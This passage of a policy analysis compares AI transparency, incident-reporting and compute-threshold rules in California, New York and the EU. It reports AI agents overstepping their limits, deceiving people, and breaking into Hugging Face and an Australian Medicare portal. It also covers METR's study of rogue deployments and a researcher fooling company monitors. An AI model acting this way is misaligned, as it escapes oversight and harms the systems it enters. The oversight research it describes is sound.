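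The EU, unlike California, requires a company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would stop holding. If a company argues that its model is safe because nobody can get past its filters, it should list a successful attack on the filters as one such condition. The AI Office then knows what to watch for after release.

Outside evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly how much access and time they had, so a company that gave them four days risks being contradicted if it calls the test thorough.

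The AI Office gets enough detail to challenge a company's conclusions, though the public may never see that detail. Californians can read the company's report but can't check most of its conclusions.

### Topic, result and method

Content rules can require three levels of detail. A topic rule requires the company to address a subject, a result rule requires it to state what it found, and a method rule requires enough information for an expert to judge whether the finding is right.

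Under a topic rule, a company could address the claim that its model does not give serious help with biological weapons by writing, "We assessed whether the model gives serious help with biological weapons." Nobody could show that this sentence was false unless the company had made no assessment.

Under a rule that requires only results, a developer might write, "The model does not give serious help with biological weapons. It scored 47 percent on our laboratory test, below our limit of 60 percent." Readers can't tell from this whether the test was hard, whether the safeguards were on, or where the limit came from.

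A method rule would produce something like this, again with invented numbers:

> We were concerned that the model could help a novice grow a known pathogen. We asked it 300 questions about why laboratory experiments fail, each with several correct answers to find. Two virologists from outside the company checked the answer key. We tested the released version and a copy with its safeguards off, ten times each, with web search. The copy did better, averaging 47 percent (95% confidence interval 41 to 53), with a best run of 55 percent. Thirty biology graduates with internet access averaged 60 percent. Before testing, we decided that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence against serious help, and that we would run a trial with novices if the score was higher. The questions don't test whether the model can guide someone through hands-on lab work.

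An expert could now use the evidence to dispute the company's limit. People with no biology training might score 20 percent on the same questions, so an adviser that scores 47 percent could help them a great deal, and perhaps the limit should have been lower. The company might still be right.

SB 53 doesn't require smaller developers to address danger in their system cards. It requires large developers to report the results of their risk assessments, and the EU Code requires developers to describe how they did the assessments.

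### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a method rule for one kind of evidence, tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skill in which a model answers a fixed set of questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is meant to inform
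- how the test was built and marked
- how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities
- the model's scores, with their uncertainty
- how people or other comparison points scored
- how the company interpreted the results

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. To earn half a point on the meaning of a score, for example, a company must state whether the test can provide strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. To earn the full point, it must state which scores would count as that evidence, why, and whether it chose them before or after the test.

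McCaslin and colleagues asked whether a card gives specific details about a test, such as the question-writers' experience and whether somebody independent had reviewed the answers. They avoided asking whether it describes how the test was developed, because vague questions tend to get vague answers. Drafters of laws could use the same technique. Only information in the card itself counts, because readers shouldn't have to search through other papers to interpret a score.

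STREAM doesn't cover trials that compare novices with and without access to a model, like the one in the made-up bioweapon clause, although an appendix gives preliminary advice on them. Its criteria also apply only to reporting, so a company could meet every one while describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

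### How three cards scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published all three in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The researchers chose them partly because they were more detailed than most.

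No test in the Gemini card met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even partially. The best test in the Claude card met 11 of 23. In the o3 card, a test of laboratory protocols met 11 of 20, but a set of long questions about biological risk met only 8 of 22, so quality varied within the same card.

A company that copied the best entry for each criterion would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partially, including eight fully. (The total is 23 rather than 28 because alternatives, such as human and automatic marking, count once.) Many of the missing details would have been easy to add. The number of questions and the scores of human experts, for example, were often in the paper that introduced the test.

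None of the cards met the other seven criteria. In particular, none included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

The scores depend on judgement. Two of the researchers usually rated each test independently and then settled disagreements with the third's help, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini card. The researchers invited the companies to object before finalising the ratings. Three cards are too few to represent the industry. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so cards written since SB 53 took effect may score higher.

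### One virology test in three cards

All three companies used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Comparing their published results shows how differently companies can report on the same risk.

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Choose the one correct answer | Find all the correct answers | Choose the one correct answer |
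| Scores of human experts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question | No | No | No |

In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 had both scored 59 percent on a virology test. A reader would conclude that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. OpenAI hadn't hidden anything, since it had named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder one only afterwards. But few readers could have guessed that the format masked progress, because the card didn't warn that it might.

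In its card, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed on every test. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts to Google's chart and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison flatters the model because the experts had taken the harder format of that test. Even so, a regulator reading Google's card would learn only that the model was better than its predecessors, which is very different from learning that it was about as good as an expert.

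Anthropic disclosed more about how it interpreted its results, because it published a threshold for each test. OpenAI also set "indicative thresholds" in advance but kept them internal. Neither company explained what combination of evidence would have led to a higher risk rating.

Anthropic's card also included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers can't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for plans, or how detailed an answer had to be. But they can use the number of questions to estimate the margin of error. If a model gets half of the 33 questions right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so its true ability could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 questions.

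Anthropic also ran a controlled trial of how much its model helped people to acquire and plan bioweapons. McCaslin and colleagues consider such trials valuable, but say outsiders may learn little from them without being able to examine the methods.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure across the industry by scoring companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover training data, labour, computing, the model itself and its effects after release. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, reports an average of about 41 across 13 companies.

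IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Part of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the Index. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added companies that scored low, such as xAI. Small drops like Amazon's 2 points, Anthropic's 5 and Google's 6 may not reflect a real decline in transparency. Changes in the Index are a less likely explanation for Meta's fall from 60 to 31, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports, or Mistral's loss of 37 points. Some companies also stopped disclosing information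 they had previously published. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Scores rose in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports against the full list of indicators. On average, each company disclosed information for the first time on about 17 of them. So asking companies about a specific list got them to publish more, even though no law required it. But voluntary disclosure can also decline, as some companies' scores did the following year.

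A company can earn points on the Index by describing its energy use, so the Index isn't a safety score. But its findings about testing agree with the STREAM results. Companies usually published test results but seldom gave enough detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat a test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If a model has seen the answers to a biology test during training, its score exaggerates the danger, and if it has seen the dangerous requests used to test its refusals, it will look safer than it is.

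### What a company may leave out

SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These duties apply only to information that would otherwise be in the document. SB 53 requires summaries, so a company that never mentions how many questions it asked hasn't redacted anything and owes no explanation. Under a rule that required companies to report their methods, leaving out the number would be either a breach or a redaction that the company had to justify.

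McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement about them in the system card. For example, the institute could confirm that the elicitation followed good practice without revealing techniques that would help attackers. Readers would still have to trust the institute. They have less assurance under SB 53, because the company keeps the full text and perhaps nobody else will read it unless the attorney general investigates.

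A company can often black out the dangerous details of a test question instead of withholding the whole question. In the standard's model example, a company prints a question about modifying a pathogen but blacks out the pathogen, the genes and the steps of the answer. Readers can still see that the task calls for a full laboratory protocol, and the company tells them that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. Publishing one question also does little to spoil a private test.

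Companies also choose which results to report, and may leave out those from a model with its safeguards off. STREAM asks for results under different conditions, or a statement that no such results exist. The EU Code requires all relevant results, but the company decides which are relevant.

The Code's random samples help the AI Office see what the tests were like, but five are too few to reveal rare failures. If 5 percent of a model's answers were dangerous, five random samples would include at least one of them only about 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^5). The office can ask for more samples, and 60 would raise the chance to about 95 percent. It would also need to make sure the samples were random, for example by choosing the transcript numbers itself.

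A longer system card can contain more evidence but be harder to use. SB 53 requires companies to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", but lets them put the required summaries inside a larger system card, so a worrying result could appear once, in a late chapter, among dozens of reassuring ones. STREAM asks companies to flag any test that isn't central to their safety assessment, which helps readers find the tests that are. Legislators could go further and require a first page that gives, under fixed headings, the main test result, the company's conclusion and its biggest doubt for each catastrophic risk.

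### Rules against false statements

None of this helps if the company lies. McCaslin and colleagues say, for example, that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is sensible because it protects a company whose careful test turned out to be wrong. Without it, companies would avoid publishing any conclusion.

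The ban on false statements works best when companies have to be specific. If a company wrote that it had asked 300 questions when it had asked 30, a prosecutor could prove the falsehood from its records. If it wrote that its testing was "extensive", the prosecutor would have to argue about what that word means. So a law that punishes false statements without requiring detailed ones gives lawyers a reason to keep the card vague. A method rule prevents this by making the company provide details that could be shown to be false.

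Selective reporting is harder to prosecute than making false statements. A card that mentioned only the mildest of three results might mislead without containing a false sentence, and a court would have to decide how misleading an omission must be to break the law.

### From "it is disclosed" to "it is safer"

The California State Assembly wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "focuses on transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Publishing a system card can make people safer in this way only if somebody reads it, understands it and can act on what they learn.

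Some people do read system cards closely, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, but they are mostly a small group of specialists with more cards to read every month.

How well readers understand a model depends on how much detail its system card gives. Even a specialist who read the o3 card carefully would have missed the model's progress in virology, because the evidence came from a test that someone else ran later.

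A complete system card can make readers too confident in the tests it reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common layer of reporting on AI tests, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high score for complete documentation as proof that the tests were good. A buyer who saw that a card met all 28 STREAM criteria might draw the same conclusion even if the company never suggested it.

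Acting on a disclosure is the hardest step under California's law, SB 53. Suppose a large developer honestly reported that its model gives expert-level help with biological weapons and that it was releasing the model anyway. The developer would have met the content rule and made no false statement, so the attorney general could seek a penalty only if the release broke the company's own framework. Customers could refuse to buy the model, but they are not the people most at risk from a bioweapon.

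According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. However, if officials at its AI Office misjudge a Model Report, outside experts probably won't be able to correct them, because they haven't seen the report.

Disclosure can also improve safety before anybody reads the card, because staff who know they must publish their method may choose a better one. Once the card is public, companies can copy each other's best practices, as Reed and colleagues recommend, and researchers get the details they need to design better tests. These benefits come mainly from method rules, because a company can't learn much about testing from a rival's statement that its model passed.

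## Reporting between releases

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, and may never release it. Internal uses include writing code, running experiments and testing other models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

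Several safety goals depend on what happens before a model is released. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as the weights exist. Staff can misuse a version that still lacks the safeguards the public will get. The company's AI agents can break out of a test, switch off a monitor or tamper with the code that trains the next model. A system card published on release day comes too late to prevent any of this, and a developer that never releases the model does not have to publish one.

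Obligations can cover the period between releases by requiring reports at fixed intervals or after something goes wrong.

### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another "reasonable schedule" in writing. The office can spot a late summary much more easily than an incomplete one.

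The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to send. It couldn't skip assessments forever, because its safety framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, but it can largely decide how often to do them.

The office must let only staff with a "specific need to know" read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. Secrecy helps protect the company's defences. But the act doesn't require the office to review the summaries, as it does with incident reports, and it gives officials no instructions for dealing with a worrying summary.

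New York's version is somewhat stronger. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, any schedule other than the quarterly one needs the state's agreement, and the state may share the summaries with other government bodies.

A model may also spend just weeks inside a company before release, while summaries are due every three months. If a model stays internal for six weeks and a summary is due every 13 weeks, the chance that one falls due before release is 6/13, or about 46 percent. More than half the time, the public would get the model before the state got a summary that could cover it. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This trigger would produce reports sooner but would be harder to check than a quarterly deadline, so a law could require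 both.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR tried a more demanding kind of periodic report, in which outsiders did the assessing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. The resulting Frontier Risk Report covers February and March and is dated 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

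METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on all four, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the project. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, in which the advocacy group Secure AI Now urges Congress to require assessments like this, says the companies had no right to approve the final report. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval for the post on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

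METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises how it examined the agents' abilities, their motives and the safeguards around them.

METR measured agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

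To assess the agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, its own tests and private company reports. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how hard the agent had tried to hide this. Agents facing difficult tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

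The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and the METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic disabled or fooled some of them with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR judged that current models would struggle to carry out the same attack, because they do their hard thinking in written reasoning, which a company can monitor.

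METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR based its reassurance about monitoring partly on its own tests of how well models performed without written reasoning, and partly on the companies' statements that they had not trained the reasoning to look legible. A law requiring such assessments could make companies give these statements formally, with a penalty for false ones.

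The conclusion about hiding applies only when a company is actively investigating. A month after METR published the report, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and OpenAI didn't notice for nearly two months. The incident shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed when nobody is looking for them, though it was not the kind of rogue deployment METR had studied.

The companies took part voluntarily, so any of them could decline next time, and the exercise left out other frontier developers such as xAI. The findings also came out at least seven weeks after the period they describe. Even so, METR makes a good case that, for the risk of misbehaving agents, assessing a whole company at intervals is more promising than assessing one model at its release. The company's monitors, passwords and alarm responders may change while the model stays the same.

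### Which incidents developers must report

A periodic report can't give prompt warning of an accident that happens the day after it is filed. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), cited the governor's expert working group, which thought that mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users would together produce the most evidence. The final act includes both kinds of reporting.

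The three main texts differ in what they count as an incident and how quickly developers must report it. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have required developers to report within 72 hours, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the details for Europe.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
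|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | "Serious incidents", including disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, property or the environment |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
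| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

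Under the two American definitions, a developer usually has to report an incident only if somebody has been hurt. "Harm from a catastrophic risk" requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A developer must report deception even if nobody was hurt, but only if the model was trying to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to bring it out, and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes the initial judgement on all of these points.

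The EU's categories look broader, but the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it also adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which doesn't mention them. So a company could argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach caused one of the harms the Act lists, such as serious damage to property. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on reporting serious incidents doesn't settle this, because it covers high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

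### Testing the deadlines on two incidents

OpenAI's agents caused the two best-documented incidents of 2026. In June, an internal agent researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. In July, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The table applies each deadline to both incidents as if the law or code had covered them. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage. Most of the Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents that the Australian government released to parliament.

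| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | 11–13 July | 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) |
| The victim's own discovery | Disclosed publicly on 16 July | None before OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI's discovery | 20 July | By 12 August |
| New York deadline (72 hours) | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU deadline for cybersecurity breaches (5 days) | 25 July | 17 August |
| California deadline (15 days) | 4 August | 27 August |
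| What OpenAI did | Published its technical report on 26 August | Emailed the Australian government on 10 September |

In the Hugging Face case, the start of the reporting period is debatable. New York's period can start once a developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief, even if it hasn't yet reached a conclusion. A regulator might say that OpenAI had those facts on 16 July, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly and OpenAI had records of its own agents' activity. The deadline would then have been 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected the two. OpenAI could reply that it had stored the records but hadn't yet learned what was in them.

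It is harder to say whether the attack was a reportable incident at all. No one reported deaths, injuries or damage near a billion dollars, so under California's law it would have to count as deception. The law's test exemption might not help OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. But the state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this materially raised catastrophic risk. KQED and Politico treated the attack as outside California's rules.

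New York copied California's definition, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference. The EU Code fits better because it names cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, but the doubt about the AI Act's definition would remain.

The Medicare access is even further from meeting the American definitions. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as finding "no evidence of patient records being accessed". Under the EU Code, a company could say the breach wasn't serious.

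Even a report that met California's deadline might not have reached Australia. The state may forward incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the US federal government, but the act doesn't mention foreign governments. None of the three texts explicitly requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered, though that organisation can often do the most with the information.

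OpenAI voluntarily told Australia about the breach 29 days after its security team recorded it, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the email about 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Drafters could shorten this delay by requiring the developer to notify a named contact at the national cybersecurity agency and get a reply.

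OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and then provide a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Waiting for that reason is hard to justify under the EU Code, because the initial report needs only basic facts, such as dates, harm, the model involved and the company's response, and the company can note what it doesn't yet know. Root-cause analysis can come later.

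### Incidents the developer hasn't noticed

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the Medicare access, and 55 of those days passed before it recorded the breach. Under New York's 72-hour rule, Australia would have learned about the breach after 58 days. A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of a breach could not have shortened the first 55 days.

Such deadlines also favour developers that don't search their records for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare access because, after the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed what Information Age calls "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a rival's agents had done the same thing but the rival had never searched its records, it would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer.

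Drafters can deal with this by requiring developers to search for incidents. If a developer reviewed all its agents' activity every 90 days, an incident at a random time would wait 45 days on average for the next review. With weekly reviews, the average wait would be three and a half days. The EU Code goes some way towards such a duty by requiring companies to track incidents, make it easier for outsiders to report them, and check sources such as news stories, social media posts and incident databases. A search of the news could have alerted OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack but not to the Medicare access, which nobody outside had noticed. The monitoring that OpenAI asked California in August to require would be more useful in such cases.

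A wider legal definition of a reportable incident and better detection can matter more than a shorter deadline. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents, the developer notices 60, and the definition covers a quarter of those 60. Authorities would hear about 15 incidents, whether the deadline was three days or 15 days. If the definition covered every incident the developer noticed, they would hear about 60. If the definition stayed the same but the developer noticed 90, they would hear about 22 or 23.

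If the law required an urgent report for every small escape, officials would receive too many reports and companies might investigate less. Near misses could go into the quarterly summaries instead. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to an actual incident. A quarterly count would be more useful if the developer also had to state how much of its agents' activity it had searched, since a count of zero could otherwise mean that nobody had looked.

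Outsiders will see little of this information. California and New York keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised, combined figures once a year. California's first figures are due from 1 January 2027. If they show no critical safety incidents in the year of the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, legislators will have a reason to revisit the definition of a critical safety incident.

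## Reporting and limiting training compute

Most of the duties described so far begin when a company uses or releases a model, or after something goes wrong. A duty that begins sooner must depend on something outsiders can observe before the model exists. Drafters usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

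Training compute can be measured as a number, so a rule based on it leaves less room for argument than one that relies on words like "material". A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The largest runs need tens of thousands of chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide because of their heavy power and cooling equipment. Chips are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies.

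Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission, cites a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute predicted text better. The link is much weaker for any single skill, and safety goals often concern single skills, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon.

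### Calculating training compute

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let a company estimate its training compute by multiplying four numbers:

> training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak used × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 35 percent of that in practice. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 27 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and 2.7 times the California threshold of 10²⁶. The run would pass the EU threshold on its fourth day and the California threshold on its 34th.

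Outsiders may be able to estimate how many chips a company has and how long a run lasted, but they can't see what share of peak performance the chips reached. If the run lasted only 30 days, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ at 35 percent of peak, just under California's threshold, and 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50 percent. The Commission also accepts estimates that are within 30 percent, so a company could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that had used slightly more than 10²⁵.

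A company can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the run above. The Commission lets companies choose either method. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both, since a large difference between the results would give officials a reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

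### Deciding whom the rules cover

Drafters use compute to decide whom a law covers, which training runs developers must report, or how large a run can be. These uses are easy to confuse because all three can rely on the same compute threshold, but they protect people to very different degrees.

California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which developers their AI laws cover. The EU uses two thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the first, 10²³ FLOP, helps to identify a general-purpose model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest this classification, and the Commission can also apply it to a model below the second threshold.

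A compute threshold of this kind only determines which models are subject to other duties, such as testing. It can therefore protect no better than those duties do, and it protects less well if some dangerous models fall below it. If 20 percent of dangerous models fell below the threshold and the required tests missed 30 percent of the rest, the overall miss rate would be 44 percent (20 + 0.3 × 80).

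### Reporting a run in advance

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about any model they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and California's SB 53 did not restore the reporting requirement.

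The EU requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty extends to the planning phase because companies allocate computing power in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can be sure, about one to three weeks before the main training begins, that they will cross the threshold. A developer that uses the full two weeks could therefore notify the Commission anywhere from a week before training starts to a week after.

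They would prefer a first notice when the company settles its compute budget, typically three to four weeks before training, followed by fuller reports when training ends and when the model is final. For a 90-day run, this would give officials about four months to prepare. SecureBio had only four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, so even a notice with just a date and a number could help evaluators plan.

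Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes reporting much more, including the model's expected abilities, the cluster's location, any biological data in the training set, and how many weeks outside testers will get. Officials could compare these items and, for example, ask a company why it expected only modest abilities from an enormous training run.

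Companies may object that such reports would reveal their costs and release dates to competitors, or help attackers find the cluster. Belfield suggests giving sensitive details only to the company's home government. He also doubts that locations will stay secret for long, since the newest clusters are so large that their power supplies are visible in satellite images. The paperwork would cost little compared with the training run, because the company already has the information.

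Advance notice of a training run covers the months before release, which a system card does not. But a company can report a dangerous run on time, complete it and use the model internally. Officials can act on the warning only if another law lets them.

### Capping runs

A cap forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. No government has adopted one, but researchers have proposed several for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap training compute, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The highest caps are a thousand times the lowest, which shows how little researchers agree about where danger begins.

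A cap on training compute preserves more of the safety goal than a notice requirement does, because it forbids companies to train models above the limit. It stops dangerous models only if they need more compute than the cap allows, and it also forbids large models that would have been harmless. Developers would have a strong incentive to get more capability out of each permitted operation, much as the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile when SALT I limited launchers but not warheads.

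Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. At 10¹⁹, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, giving inspectors far longer to notice it.

### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed falls threefold a year and a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a model of the same ability will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 9). That would be well below the threshold in California's law and just above the EU's.

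Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen almost threefold a year, with a range of five to 14 months per halving. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would need 3 × 10²⁵ in two years at the slowest rate and 3.6 × 10²⁴ at the fastest, which is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The researchers measured how well models predict text, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could be falling faster or slower.

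A regulator who wanted to keep covering the same abilities would have to lower the threshold every year. But companies have also been spending more on training, and Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a company now training at a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about a year and a half even if it stayed fixed. Lowering it as well would cover far more models than a regulator with a few dozen experts could examine.

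Erben and colleagues suggest using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than everything above a fixed level of ability. One option is to set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, so that it rises automatically. This would keep the workload manageable. But a dangerous model would escape scrutiny as soon as somebody trained a much bigger one, even though the older model would be just as dangerous.

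### Compute that the count leaves out

Developers now use more compute for post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and often rewards it for solving problems. The EU counts this compute, but it affects ability differently from earlier training. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had gained more from extra post-training on a smaller model. If that estimate is right, a threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

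Thresholds also don't count the compute spent when people use a model. If a model solves a hard problem in 10 percent of attempts, a user who can recognise a correct answer and makes 20 attempts will get one about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts.

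*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and use-time compute. This would describe a model's ability better than training compute alone, but it would be much less convenient for drafters, because the developer can't know the use-time compute before training and a customer can raise it later by paying for more attempts.

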